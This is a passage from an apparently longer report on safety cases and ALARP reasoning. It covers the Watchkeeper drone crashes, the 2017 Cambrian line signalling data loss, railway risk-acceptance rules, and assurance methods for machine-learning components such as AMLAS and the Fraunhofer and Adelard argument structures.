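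The panel listed the vacancy as an observation, its category for matters not relevant to the accident. That seems too generous, because an independent adviser's job is to challenge decisions like the one to treat the fault as a capability issue. Nobody can show that an adviser would have changed the outcome. The panel did recommend that the project team have uninterrupted independent advice, and that it obtain and record an independent evaluation of the technical information behind its safety case.

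The duty holders also had few people on their own staff who could question what they were told. The Army considered a Watchkeeper qualification desirable for 11 posts in the chain of supervision, including the delivery duty holder's, but nobody in those posts had one. The flying supervisor at Boscombe Down was not qualified on the aircraft either, and had to rely on the crew's captain and the officer who authorised the flight. The weakness was more in expertise than in diligence, since Garwood thought the delivery duty holder's organisation was proactive and its framework sound.

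Even so, the duty holders knew enough to act. They could see, without understanding the landing logic, that an unexplained set of conditions could defeat it and that master override made a crash more likely. They could have allowed the override only when fuel was low or another emergency left no alternative, and required a clear view of the runway for routine training. Under DE&S's 2013 guidance, a risk awaiting a permanent fix was ALARP only if it had a costed programme and interim measures. Watchkeeper had no such programme for its landing software, and crews were still free to land in fog.

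A duty holder who asks only whether a risk is ALARP will get the project team's answer. For Watchkeeper, asking for every known way the software could register a false landing would have revealed more, because nobody could have supplied a complete list.

### Blocked probes and a failed back-up

Both aircraft lost in 2017 crashed into the sea. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) describes a Thales test flight on 3 February to find icing conditions and try a new de-icing system. WK042 was a later version of the aircraft, and assessors were checking that version's software against the second-highest level of DO-178B, the predecessor of the current civil standard for airborne software.

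The aircraft detected no ice as it climbed in stages to 8,800 feet, which it reached about 40 minutes after take-off. On the way down it reported repeated faults in the units that measure air pressure. It then pitched up and down about once every 27 seconds for some ten minutes before falling into Cardigan Bay.

Watchkeeper calculated its airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, measured by two probes. The computer compared their measurements with each other and with estimated values, discarded any that looked wrong and averaged the rest. The software could estimate the aircraft's angle to the airflow if the probes could not supply it, but it always relied on measured pressure for airspeed. According to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762*, long exposure to cloud and rain had blocked the probes, and the software reacted to the false airspeed by flying the aircraft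 too fast at some moments and close to a stall at others.

Two probes protect well against random faults, but these two were flying through the same cloud, and whatever blocked one was likely to block the other. If each failed independently on one flight in 100, both would fail on one flight in 10,000. A safety case that multiplied the probabilities in this way would have greatly underestimated the risk.

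The WK042 panel found that certification was not a factor in this loss. The regulator had identified real gaps in the evidence behind the 2013 "Limited Assurance", but there is no basis for saying that closing them would have saved this aircraft. The finding concerns one accident with one cause, so it does not show that the evidence was adequate.

Nobody was at much risk, because the trial took place over the sea in a danger area reserved for such flights. Thales could take that precaution without knowing how the software would fail, and it protected people when the software failed in a way that nobody had planned for. It did not protect the aircraft, so the risk to life in a trial can be ALARP even if the trial ends in an expensive loss.

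WK043 crashed in the same bay seven weeks later, on 24 March. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) records that a panel assembled a fortnight after the crash. Janes reported that the probable cause was a computer failure in the flight-control system, which meant a back-up component was not working. Lieutenant General Felton, who by then headed the safety authority, wrote that neither MOD nor Thales fully understood the technical detail of how Watchkeeper worked. The WK006 panel had asked the project team to obtain a full description of the flight-control logic for much the same reason.

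The inquiries had by then recommended more than 50 changes to the aircraft, its procedures and the way people operated it. Another Watchkeeper came down in a lane near West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018, again without injuries, according to Wikishire's *West Wales Airport*. A lane is a worse place to crash than a runway or the sea because the operator cannot keep the public out of it. The project team had argued that a failed landing would end on the runway, but that argument applied to one fault and could not extend to the whole aircraft.

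Watchkeeper also did less for the Army than planned, which reduced the benefit that a duty holder could weigh against its risks. UK Parliament's *Written evidence* lists requirements that the ministry marked "not accepted" when it accepted the later version, including training for warfighting and locating a fixed target to within ten metres. In November 2024 the defence secretary, John Healey, announced that the Army would retire the aircraft, and it left service in March 2025.

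## Railway signalling software and the Cambrian line failure

A company that wants to make a change on Britain's main-line railways decides for itself whether the change is safe enough, but it must use a method prescribed by law. The method offers three ways to accept a risk, and only one involves estimating how often the new software will fail. This kind of reasoning went wrong on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales. One morning in October 2017, the line's signalling computers were not sending trains the speed limits that protected people at seven level crossings, although the signallers' screen still showed those limits in force. Network Rail, which owns the track, had accepted the system's safety case after an independent assessor and a review panel examined it.

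### How a railway company approves a change

The industry's general guidance is *Taking Safe Decisions*, from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a not-for-profit body whose members are railway companies. According to Rail Technology Magazine's *How the rail industry takes safe decisions*, it covers monitoring whether an operation is safe, choosing what to change, and making sure the change is safe. The current issue dates from 2019. RSSB's *Taking Safe Decisions and CSMs* lists separate guidance on using cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safeguard is reasonably practicable.

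Gilmartin and Sobun, in *Sound safety decisions for a high performing railway*, report on a review by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the safety regulator, which found that most companies tested reasonable practicability before adopting a safety measure, but did so inconsistently. Declining a new safeguard is easier to defend than making safety worse to save money, which Gilmartin, in *Is there a balance between safety and costs?*, calls extremely hard to justify.

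For the third activity, making the change, companies use the Common Safety Method. It comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU. ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) explains how it works. The company proposing a change first asks whether the change affects safety, and then whether it is significant. The company judges significance using six criteria: the worst credible result of a failure, novelty, complexity, how well the company can monitor the change, whether it can reverse the change, and what other changes it has made recently. The regulation sets no thresholds for these criteria.

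A significant change must go through the full process, and an independent assessor must check both the process and its results. But the assessor cannot question the company's decision about whether a change is significant, so a company that wrongly treats new software as a minor change avoids independent assessment as well as the full process. ORR may check how the company reached that decision.

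### Three routes to accepting a hazard

The company defines the system, lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard and deals with each by one or more of three routes.

The first is to follow a code of practice. The company must show that the code controls the particular hazard. It must also show that the railway industry widely accepts the code or, failing that, justify the code to the assessor. The company does not have to estimate a failure rate. This is the railway version of the good practice that HSE expects firms to follow.

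A company can instead compare the new system with a similar one already in service, called a reference system. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. The new system must do a similar job in similar conditions, with similar connections to other equipment. The company also needs a failure rate for the reference system, which ORR expects it to work out from the number of dangerous failures, the number of units in service and their hours of operation.

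Suppose 100 copies of an older signalling computer have each run for 20 hours a day over ten years without a dangerous failure. Those 7.3 million hours support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the computer has less than one dangerous failure in 2.4 million hours. The strictest railway target is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, a rate about 400 times lower. ORR therefore considers service history alone unlikely to prove that a high-integrity system is safe enough. The company also needs evidence that the old system was soundly engineered, and must give the new one the same redundancy, design principles and quality processes.

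The remaining route is explicit risk estimation, in which the company estimates, in words or numbers, how often each hazard will cause harm and how severe the harm will be. ORR wants the result to be robust enough that minor changes in the assumptions do not significantly change the safety requirements. The two engineers who made estimates for the helicopter software would have had trouble meeting that condition, because their estimates differed by a factor of 2.5 and so fell in different risk classes.

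Explicit estimation is the only route that requires the company itself to judge whether it has reduced the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. On the other two, meeting the code or matching the reference system normally replaces that judgement. If a company applies the routes correctly to every hazard and puts suitable controls in place, ORR will not normally ask for more evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This avoids much argument over unavailable figures, but it makes the choice of code or reference system very important.

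For electronic and programmable systems, the regulation also sets design targets that apply when a company estimates risk in numbers:

| If the failure could lead directly to | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours to show it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic accident, typically affecting many people and killing several | 1 in a billion operating hours | 3 billion |
| A critical accident, typically affecting very few people and killing at least one | 1 in 10 million operating hours | 30 million |

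Once the company has demonstrated the target rate, it does not have to reduce that risk further, whereas ordinary ALARP has no such stopping point. But few companies could demonstrate either rate by counting failures. The technical specification for the Cambrian line's signalling therefore stated that for rates below one in a billion "a SIL 4 process will be applicable", which means that a company asked for a failure rate ends up following a code of practice.

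### The railway software standards

That code is a family of European standards. EN 50126 covers safety management and safety integrity levels, EN 50128 covers software development, and EN 50129 covers the safety case and approval of each system. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes the editions that applied to the Cambrian project.

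Under EN 50128, developers turn the client's needs into system requirements, then software requirements, then a design and finally code, checking each stage against the one before. They then test the code against each earlier stage in reverse order. The client has to help write the first requirements because it knows how it will operate the system.

EN 50129 requires designers to look for any single failure that could defeat the whole system. It also distinguishes between safety cases for a reusable product, a type of application and a particular installation. A supplier can reuse a sound product safety case on many railways, so each railway has to examine only what is specific to it.

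### Speed limits lost in a restart

The Cambrian lines have had no conventional trackside signals since 2011. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to move, along with its maximum speed, and the driver reads both on a screen in the cab. The system was Britain's pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System.

Shortly after 11pm on 19 October 2017, a train requested a stretch of track that the computer had already allocated to another train. This conflict made the software restart, as its designers intended. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. The signallers checked their screen, saw every temporary speed restriction in place and let the trains resume.

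Three trains ran over the affected line the next morning without their drivers reporting anything. At about 10:02 a fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. The restriction was there to give people at a level crossing enough time to see a train coming. Someone who can see 200 metres along the track has 24 seconds to cross in front of a train at 30 km/h, but nine at 80 km/h. The fourth train's driver reported the fault, and nobody was hurt.

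The radio block centre stored permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart, but kept temporary ones in memory that did not. A second computer, called GEST, held a copy of the temporary limits and was supposed to send it again after a restart. GEST also ran the screen on which signallers entered and checked these limits.

The GEST server program had several parts, called threads. One exchanged data with the radio block centre, another with the signallers' screen, and a third, the operation thread, passed information between them. The operation thread had stopped, probably because of corrupted data in GEST's database, so GEST sent no restrictions to the radio block centre and the screen went on showing what it had shown before the restart. No alarm monitored the operation thread. The other two threads kept running, and the alarms that monitored their connections did not sound because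 the connections still worked.

The failure would have produced two small signs. After a normal restart, the flags marking the restrictions turned red, disappeared and came back one at a time in green. With the thread stopped, they would all have reappeared at once, already green, but signallers were not required to watch the flags return. When the thread stopped, an "unknown exception" message would also have appeared on a screen inside an equipment cabinet, in a room where nobody normally worked. The user manual did not mention these messages.

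RAIB could not be certain about the corrupted data because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi STS), built a replica in a French laboratory. In the replica, a mismatched label in the database was enough to stop the operation thread, and stopping that thread reproduced the failure.

### A check that shared the fault

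The specification required SIL 4 for the control of train speeds, but GEST met only SIL 2. Ansaldo's designers tried to close the gap by relying on signallers to compare the screen with a printed list after each restart, before pressing a button to unlock the system. This check could catch a failed upload only if the screen got its information independently of the upload, but both depended on the operation thread.

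If there were 11 restarts a year and the upload failed in one restart out of 500, trains would run without their restrictions about once in 45 years. If signallers also had an independent display and missed only one failed upload in 100, this would happen about once in 4,500 years. If the display failed whenever the upload did, it would again happen about once in 45 years, however careful the signallers were.

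Ansaldo could have moved the temporary restrictions into permanent memory after the line opened, but thought this unnecessary because of the signallers' check. The mistaken belief that this check was independent would also have distorted an ALARP calculation. If one loss in 50 kills somebody at a crossing and the system runs for 20 years, then at £1m per death prevented and a generous disproportion factor of ten, the railway would have to pay up to about £88,000 for the change. An analyst who believed the check was independent would have put the limit at £880.

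Even £88,000 might not pay for a change to SIL 4 software. But all seven restrictions in force on the day of the failure concerned level crossings, and none protected damaged track. If one had protected a weakened bridge, and each loss had been expected to kill one person, the spending limit would have been £4.4m. Designers cannot know which restrictions will be in force years later, which is a good reason to require SIL 4 for all of them without a separate calculation.

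### What the safety case claimed

GEST's safety report, which Ansaldo wrote and Network Rail countersigned, relied on a version of GEST for a high-speed line in eastern France. The report stated that the French version "meets safety requirements and achieves the required SIL 2 integrity level" and that the changes for Wales preserved that level. It did not mention that the French design was unfinished.

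The French project later moved temporary restrictions into permanent memory. Its track maintenance staff entered the restrictions from a different site, so after every restart the signallers would have had to ask them to check the screen and unlock the system. The change avoided that inconvenience and also happened to remove the fault, but the Cambrian line kept the earlier design.

Several checks could have found the problem:

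| Check | What it achieved | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Required the screen always to match the radio block centre | The upload and the screen both relied on one thread |
| Software requirements | Required the screen to refresh continually | They did not call for separate data paths, so the programmers in Spain probably did not know they were needed |
| Validation | Included a test of the signallers' interface | The test could not show that the screen would stay correct, or that signallers would get an alert, if the software failed |
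| Independent assessment | Asked for an independent assessment of the French version | The assessor accepted a review of an unfinished design |
| Network Rail's review | Brought in experienced contractors and outside experts | Nobody had the task of critically examining GEST's detailed requirements |

The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came closest to exposing the weakness when it requested an assessment of the French version of GEST and put the request in its most serious category. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no product safety case because the French railway, SNCF, had not required one, and instead supplied SNCF's review of the whole French signalling system. That review had raised five issues about GEST, all since closed, and Lloyd's Register Rail closed its query because of this review. RAIB thought a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the weakness. Hitachi maintains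 that nobody could have written one, because GEST ran on commercial hardware and software.

### Recommendations and repairs

RAIB made five recommendations:

- Network Rail should adopt a mandatory procedure for its role as a client for high-integrity software.
- Hitachi should review how it identifies safety requirements and looks for weaknesses such as shared data paths.
- The industry should get better at recording and sharing lessons from software failures.
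- Network Rail and Hitachi should preserve data after any future failure on the Cambrian lines.
- Hitachi should provide a technical fix that meets SIL 4.

In a statement that RAIB published with the report, Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said that digital systems often consist of "black boxes", some of them bought off the shelf or taken from another application. It can be hard, he said, to know how each works or might fail.

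RSSB responded to the first recommendation with a new standard, RIS-0745-CCS, on the client's role in software assurance. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2023), a letter from ORR to RAIB, explains that Network Rail's licence obliges it to follow the standard or an equivalent. Much of the standard brings together practices that projects should already have been using.

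Hitachi's fix, in use since May 2022, stores temporary speed restrictions in permanent memory. In a later letter in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, Stewart (2024) reports tests showing that the 2017 failure can no longer happen. The claim that the new software meets SIL 4 rests mainly on compliance with the European standards, because conventional testing cannot guarantee how software will behave. The original software came from a process based on the same standards, so the better reason for confidence is that the system no longer has to reload the restrictions after a restart.

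### What a reference system offers a new technology

The Cambrian system opened two years before the current regulation, but its safety case used the same kind of argument as the reference-system route. That argument would have failed ORR's conditions because the French version had no service record and its users worked differently.

A clean operating record can mislead. The fault in the Cambrian system mattered only when the radio block centre restarted, which happened 11 times a year. A railway that wanted to copy the system in 2016 could have cited five years of operation, or nearly 44,000 hours, but only 55 restarts. Even if the reload had worked after every restart, that record would support a claim only that it failed less than one time in 18. A company relying on operating history therefore has to identify and count the occasions that test the safety function.

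The first user of a new technology has no reference system for the new part, but can still use the reference-system route for familiar hazards. Suppose a train has a machine-learning camera that detects people on the track and applies the existing brakes. An older train could serve as the reference for a brake failure, but the hazard of the camera failing to recognise a person in the rain would need one of the other routes.

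Later users are better off if the first one kept good records. RSSB introduced a standard form for reporting signalling failures in 2008, but left the categories for the new European system blank because nobody had enough experience of it. They were still blank in the 2016 replacement. Network Rail kept a more detailed local record of defects on the Cambrian line, but RAIB found no formal process for analysing failure reports and using the results when buying new systems.

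### Railway guidance on machine learning

ORR does not plan separate rules for AI. Its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) says that railway companies must manage digital risks, including those from AI, in the same way as traditional ones. ORR promised a digital safety strategy by the end of September 2026 and updated guidance on applying the Common Safety Method to AI by the end of December. The method is also changing, and RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* is due for review towards the end of 2026, after an updated regulation is released.

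*Enabling the effective introduction of AI solutions into rail* describes RSSB's trial version of an AI Change Toolkit. Users answer questions to define their proposed change, then assess it with questions based on the six significance criteria, and the toolkit directs them to relevant guidance. RSSB was still writing that guidance when it described the project. RSSB has also produced *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (2026), which aims to help designers avoid AI systems that make railway staff perform worse. That would be relevant to any design that relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes, as the Cambrian system did.

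Developers elsewhere in Europe face the same regulation. Europe's Rail (2025), a white paper on using machine learning to spot anomalies in train maintenance, traces the requirement through the European standard on maintenance plans, which refers to the Common Safety Method.

Machine learning has no easy route to acceptance here. ORR calls the standards in this area "new and emerging", so a company may struggle to show that the industry widely accepts one as a code of practice. Few learned components have a comparable predecessor with a long service record. Many companies will therefore have to estimate the risk explicitly, which requires either a failure rate for the learned component or a convincing argument for accepting it without one.

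## Safety arguments for machine-learning components

Several British and German groups have worked out what a convincing safety argument should contain for a component that has learned its behaviour from data, such as a camera that recognises people. The main difficulty is that nobody can write a specification that lists which combinations of pixels are a pedestrian. Testers can check conventional software against its specification, even if that specification is wrong, as Watchkeeper's was.

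Developers collect images, label the people in them and run a training program that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as learning a function h that approximates an unknown function f, which gives the right label for every image. Safety depends on how close h is to f on images that nobody collected. A single high-definition video frame contains more than six million numbers, so any training set is a tiny sample of what the camera could see.

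Evidence that the code meets its specification does much less to show that a machine-learning component is safe than it does for conventional software. A car's vision model may miss people in wheelchairs because its training images contained none, even if the training program has no bugs and the car's computer runs the model exactly as trained. Banks and Ashmore, in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that the training data capture the requirements, and they identify nine areas in which developers need confidence in those data. Requirements in this form are hard to review, because an inspector who can see that a written document lacks a clause about wheelchairs may not notice that wheelchairs are missing from a million photographs.

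### York's method applied to a pedestrian detector

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method that divides the whole development of a learned component into six stages. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in an argument pattern, a reusable outline like those in York's earlier guidance on defence software. Together, the completed patterns form the component's safety case. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Many of its examples concern a self-driving car's detector for pedestrians at a crossing.

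The scoping stage establishes what the detector must do in a particular car on particular roads. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and write a requirement that does not mention machine learning: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. They can make this requirement less strict if a conventional component would also stop the car. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so the hardest judgement about tolerability has to be made before the method starts. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking that level from an existing system, a standard or the views of experts and users.

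York's companion method, SACE, covers the safety of the whole autonomous system. *The Safety of Autonomy* sets out the wider approach and emphasises that established principles still apply, including the need to find and remove single points of failure.

Next, engineers turn the requirement into properties they can measure on a model. In the York example, the box that the detector draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person. The detector must also identify anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose and in all the lighting the car will meet. This accuracy figure does not measure how many people the car would hit. Experts then review both figures, or simulate a car that meets them, to judge whether they would make the car safe enough.

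The data stage produces three sets of images: one for building the model, one for the developers' own tests and one that a separate team keeps hidden for verification. The images must have four qualities:

- **Relevance:** they resemble what the car's camera will see, so aerial photographs of streets are no use.
- **Completeness:** they cover the expected conditions. In a road-sign example, 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations.
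- **Accuracy:** the labels are right, including the positions of people who are half hidden.
- **Balance:** no important group has too few examples.

The way data is labelled can greatly affect a model's error rate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled its labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

AMLAS explicitly allows for practicability at this stage. Nobody can safely collect many images of small children running in front of fast cars, so developers may leave that gap in the data if they explain why it is acceptable. They may also reuse JAAD, a public collection of pedestrian videos with detailed labels, but they may have to justify its limited range of crossings. AMLAS requires a reason for each gap but not an estimate of the harm it might cause.

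In the learning stage, developers keep a log of their decisions as they train many candidate models and choose one. If one candidate misses fewer people and another brakes less often for shadows, the developers have to weigh the danger of hitting a pedestrian against that of being hit from behind. The separate team then verifies the chosen model on the hidden images, which deliberately include unusually many hard cases, such as fog in low light.

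The verification team can also use mathematical proof, but its value is limited. Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving a network's answer stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 reveals little about how it performs in rain. In a more useful example from the 2025 account, engineers model fog, find the density at which the detector stops meeting its requirement, and compare that with the density they expect on the road.

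The deployment stage puts the model into the car and checks that the assumptions behind it still hold. If the designers assumed daylight, the car must measure the light and return control to a human driver when it gets too dark. The rest of the system can also compensate for the model's mistakes, for example by taking the detector's majority result over several consecutive frames. This helps most when errors are independent. A detector that misses a person in 7% of frames would then miss them in at least three frames out of five only about 0.3% of the time. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if the detector misses someone because a dark coat blends into a dark hedge, it will probably miss them in all five.

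Paterson and colleagues revised this last stage in 2025. Engineers now keep a log of deployment assumptions, check the actual hardware and software against it, and write a plan for testing the integrated system. If the car's computer needs a lighter version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely, the team must repeat its verification tests on that computer, because the earlier tests were run on a slightly different model.

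### A failure target and a separate ALARP claim

A completed AMLAS case is an argument that the detector meets its requirements, but it does not by itself show that no further improvement is reasonably practicable. In 2021, researchers at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, proposed a safety case that includes this as a separate claim. Their example is a driverless warehouse vehicle that must recognise when a person signals it to go first, where the dangerous error is detecting a signal that nobody gave.

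The first claim is that the vehicle makes this error in no more than one case in N, with a stated level of confidence. The second is that the risk from failures of the AI is ALARP because of the measures its developers took throughout its lifecycle. As in HSE's framework, establishing one claim does not establish the other. For example, a recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can reasonably build and still be too dangerous to use. Requiring both claims is stricter than the railway regulation, which requires nothing more of a company once it has demonstrated the target rate.

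Work done while building and analysing the model counts only towards the ALARP claim, because it is meant to improve the model. Final tests on data not used in development count only towards the claim that the model meets its target. The specification and the arrangements for operation support both claims. This separation prevents developers from offering a long list of quality checks as evidence of a low failure rate.

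Higher confidence requires more tests. Suppose N is 1,000 and the developers will accept only a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly confirming that the model meets the target. They then need about 9,200 tests without a false detection under the zero-failure bound, compared with 3,000 at 95% confidence. Even a model ten times better than the target would have only a 40% chance of passing all 9,200. Showing that a model meets the target may therefore cost the developers far more than developing one that does.

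To support the ALARP claim, the Fraunhofer researchers suggest tracking how much each measure improves the model and stopping once the improvements level off. A search for better training settings, for example, would continue as long as it produced reasonable gains.

### When more data or another sensor costs too much

Levelling off is a helpful sign, but it is not the same as gross disproportion. Suppose a fleet of driverless shuttles is expected to kill two pedestrians over its life because its detector misses people. Extra training images cost £500,000 a batch. The table is based on three assumptions: deaths fall in proportion to the misses, each death prevented is valued at £1m, and the disproportion factor is ten, the highest of HSE's rough factors.

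| Training images | People missed in tests | Expected deaths | Price up to which the firm must buy the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 7% | 2.00 | – |
| First extra batch | 5% | 1.43 | £5.7m |
| Second extra batch | 4.5% | 1.29 | £1.4m |
| Third extra batch | 4.4% | 1.26 | £290,000 |

The firm must buy the second batch, even though the second column shows a gain of just half a percentage point. It may refuse the third if it can predict the gain, but refusing it does not make the risk ALARP. A thermal camera that detected half the people still missed after the second batch would save about 0.64 lives, so the firm would have to fit it at any price up to £6.4m.

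The Fraunhofer structure also allows the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit to vary with the business case. That fits poorly with British practice, at least in the nuclear industry, where inspectors do not consider whether the operator can afford a measure.

The safety consultancy Adelard took a different approach in argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), including ALARP in the argument that the system's requirements are valid (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). Engineers list every control that might reduce the risk, then use a trade-off analysis to decide which are practicable. For a learned component, the list might include an ensemble (several models whose answers the system combines), a self-monitoring function or more testing.

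The templates give several possible reasons for rejecting a measure. An ensemble may cost too much to verify, respond too slowly or add too much uncertainty. More simulation may take a long time and add little confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues consider millions of miles of real-world testing impracticable because of cost and time. But they leave the cost-benefit analysis to the user and do not specify how disproportionate a cost must be to justify rejecting a measure.

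Some of these reasons concern risk more than cost. A car travelling at 30 mph covers nearly seven metres in half a second, so an ensemble that takes half a second longer to respond could make the car more dangerous even if it cost nothing. A safety case should record this kind of reason separately from a refusal to spend money, because a faster computer might remove the objection.

The Adelard templates are most useful when engineers run out of measures to reduce risk. Bloomfield and colleagues have engineers write down "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, which resemble the assurance deficits in the York guidance for defence. If the engineers can't identify any practicable design controls, the suggested responses are a separate monitor, more control by human operators, a limited deployment to gain confidence, or no deployment. The last option matters because a team could otherwise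 reject every measure for good reasons and treat the remaining risk as acceptable.

Dstl had already funded a consortium led by another consultancy, Frazer-Nash. *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (Allsopp, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents the consortium's interim work on which safety arguments can and cannot be made about such systems. A short paper with the same title (McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter, 2019) summarises the argument in five principles, which largely overlap with those of the revived Defence Standard 00-55. The last of the five is that engineers' confidence must match the software's contribution to the risk.

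None of the five principles is a test of gross disproportion, so a project team could not use them alone to decide whether to buy the third batch of images. The principle about confidence implies that a pedestrian detector needs stronger evidence than a camera that counts passengers, but it does not specify how much stronger. Conventional software has integrity levels for this purpose. Machine learning had no equivalent, so McCloskey and colleagues expected each project to need its own "bespoke" argument until people agreed on good practice.

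### What accuracy scores leave out

All of these methods rely on measurements of the model, and a good score can hide a dangerous failure. McCloskey and colleagues' conference slides describe an access-control system for 1,000 people, only ten of whom may enter. If the system refuses everybody, it is 99% accurate (the slides give 99.9%) because it is right about 990 people, but it is useless to the other ten. A detector that never reported a pedestrian would be right about nearly every frame from an empty country road.

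The slides also compare AI accuracy with the failure rates in safety cases, and conclude that AI with 99% accuracy fails at least 1,000 times as often as a typical high-integrity system. The gap is real, but the comparison mixes errors per image with failures per hour. At 30 frames a second, a detector that is wrong on 1% of frames makes 1,080 errors an hour, most of which may be harmless. Calculating a rate of harm from accuracy requires a model of the car, the road and the people on it.

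A safety requirement can be lost even when it is carefully translated into a performance target for a machine-learning component. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. They convert this and two other requirements into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. That score combines the share of real signs the detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose every test image shows a sign within 80 metres, and the detector finds 91% of the signs, locates them accurately and never gives a false alarm. It would score about 0.91 and pass, although it missed nearly twice as many signs as the original requirement allows.

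Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, and they consider missed and false signs again when choosing between models. A developer who didn't check the threshold against those requirements could still support every claim in the argument with a test result. It is safer to keep the original requirements as separate pass marks.

The same worked example shows how data can meet a requirement without representing the conditions the car will face. The car will drive in Britain, but the images come from Germany. One requirement is that all road signs in the data must be found on UK roads, so the developers remove images of irrelevant signs. The remaining images meet this requirement but still show traffic driving on the right, with most signs on the opposite side of the road from where they would be in Britain. A reviewer who only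 compared the evidence with the requirement would not notice this difference.

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues intend their templates to support engineers' own thinking. Their defeaters let reviewers record an objection such as the one about German roads, but the reviewers have to think of it first. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) collects lessons from both credible and faulty arguments, mainly for ground vehicles.

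Engineers also lack settled good practice to follow. In 2019, the autonomous systems working group SASWG offered its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* as a first step towards it. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues found few standards for autonomous and learned systems, most of them unproven in practice. For example, the Fraunhofer researchers noted that no experience or evidence showed how much of a neural network's internal activity a test set must exercise to be sufficient. A firm that follows a published method closely may therefore still have to defend each threshold itself.

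AMLAS may be becoming good practice. According to Paterson and colleagues, it has supported guidance for defence, the English health service and the car industry. Even for the systems it covers, users must combine it with guidance on the safety of the wider system.

### What users of AMLAS found

Users of the method have had the most trouble with its early stages. Paterson and colleagues recount how Festor and colleagues applied it to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The AI Clinician learns from rewards, whereas the method focuses mainly on models that learn from labelled examples. The hardest work was defining the scope and the safety requirements, because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe before they could work out how the model might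 contribute to unsafe treatment.

Borg and colleagues had a similar experience with an emergency braking system for pedestrians. They stressed context and safety requirements, and found that AMLAS helped them repeat the work systematically as the design changed. A York team completed all the stages for a wildfire alert system, building its argument around two hazards: missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

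Paterson and colleagues treat these studies as some evidence that the method is applicable. This is reasonable, though people can build a safety case without making the system any safer. They list three open questions: how to define precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the required qualities of the data on safety grounds, and how to check that the evidence stays valid in service.

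In 2025, Paterson and colleagues described a system, then in clinical trials and clinical use, that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified, in which the system correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A test that counted only correct classifications would have recorded a success. The team therefore returned to the hazard analysis on which the first stage of AMLAS depends.

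## Estimating how often a learned component fails

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as given, and Fraunhofer's two-claim structure requires developers to show that a learned component meets a numerical target. Two research teams have tried to work out such numbers. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) derives a target from the hazards of the whole system, then estimates how often a classifier will be wrong in use. Dstl funded the work, and two of its staff are co-authors. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a model's mistakes will cost and compares the total with the cost of doing the job without the model. Three of its five authors are affiliated with HSE.

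### From a collision to a target for the classifier

Dong and colleagues' main example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. Engineers use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to ask what would happen if each flow of data between the robot's parts were late, missing or wrong. If the camera's detector mislabels an object, for example, the robot may steer erratically and hit the equipment it is inspecting. The engineers turn such chains of events into a fault tree, then work back from a tolerable rate of collisions to a tolerable rate of mislabelling.

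Suppose the operator will tolerate one collision in 10,000 missions, and sonar stops the robot in time after 99 out of 100 wrong labels. The detector can then mislabel an object in at most one mission in 100. If it has to recognise 20 objects per mission, it can mislabel at most one object in 2,000.

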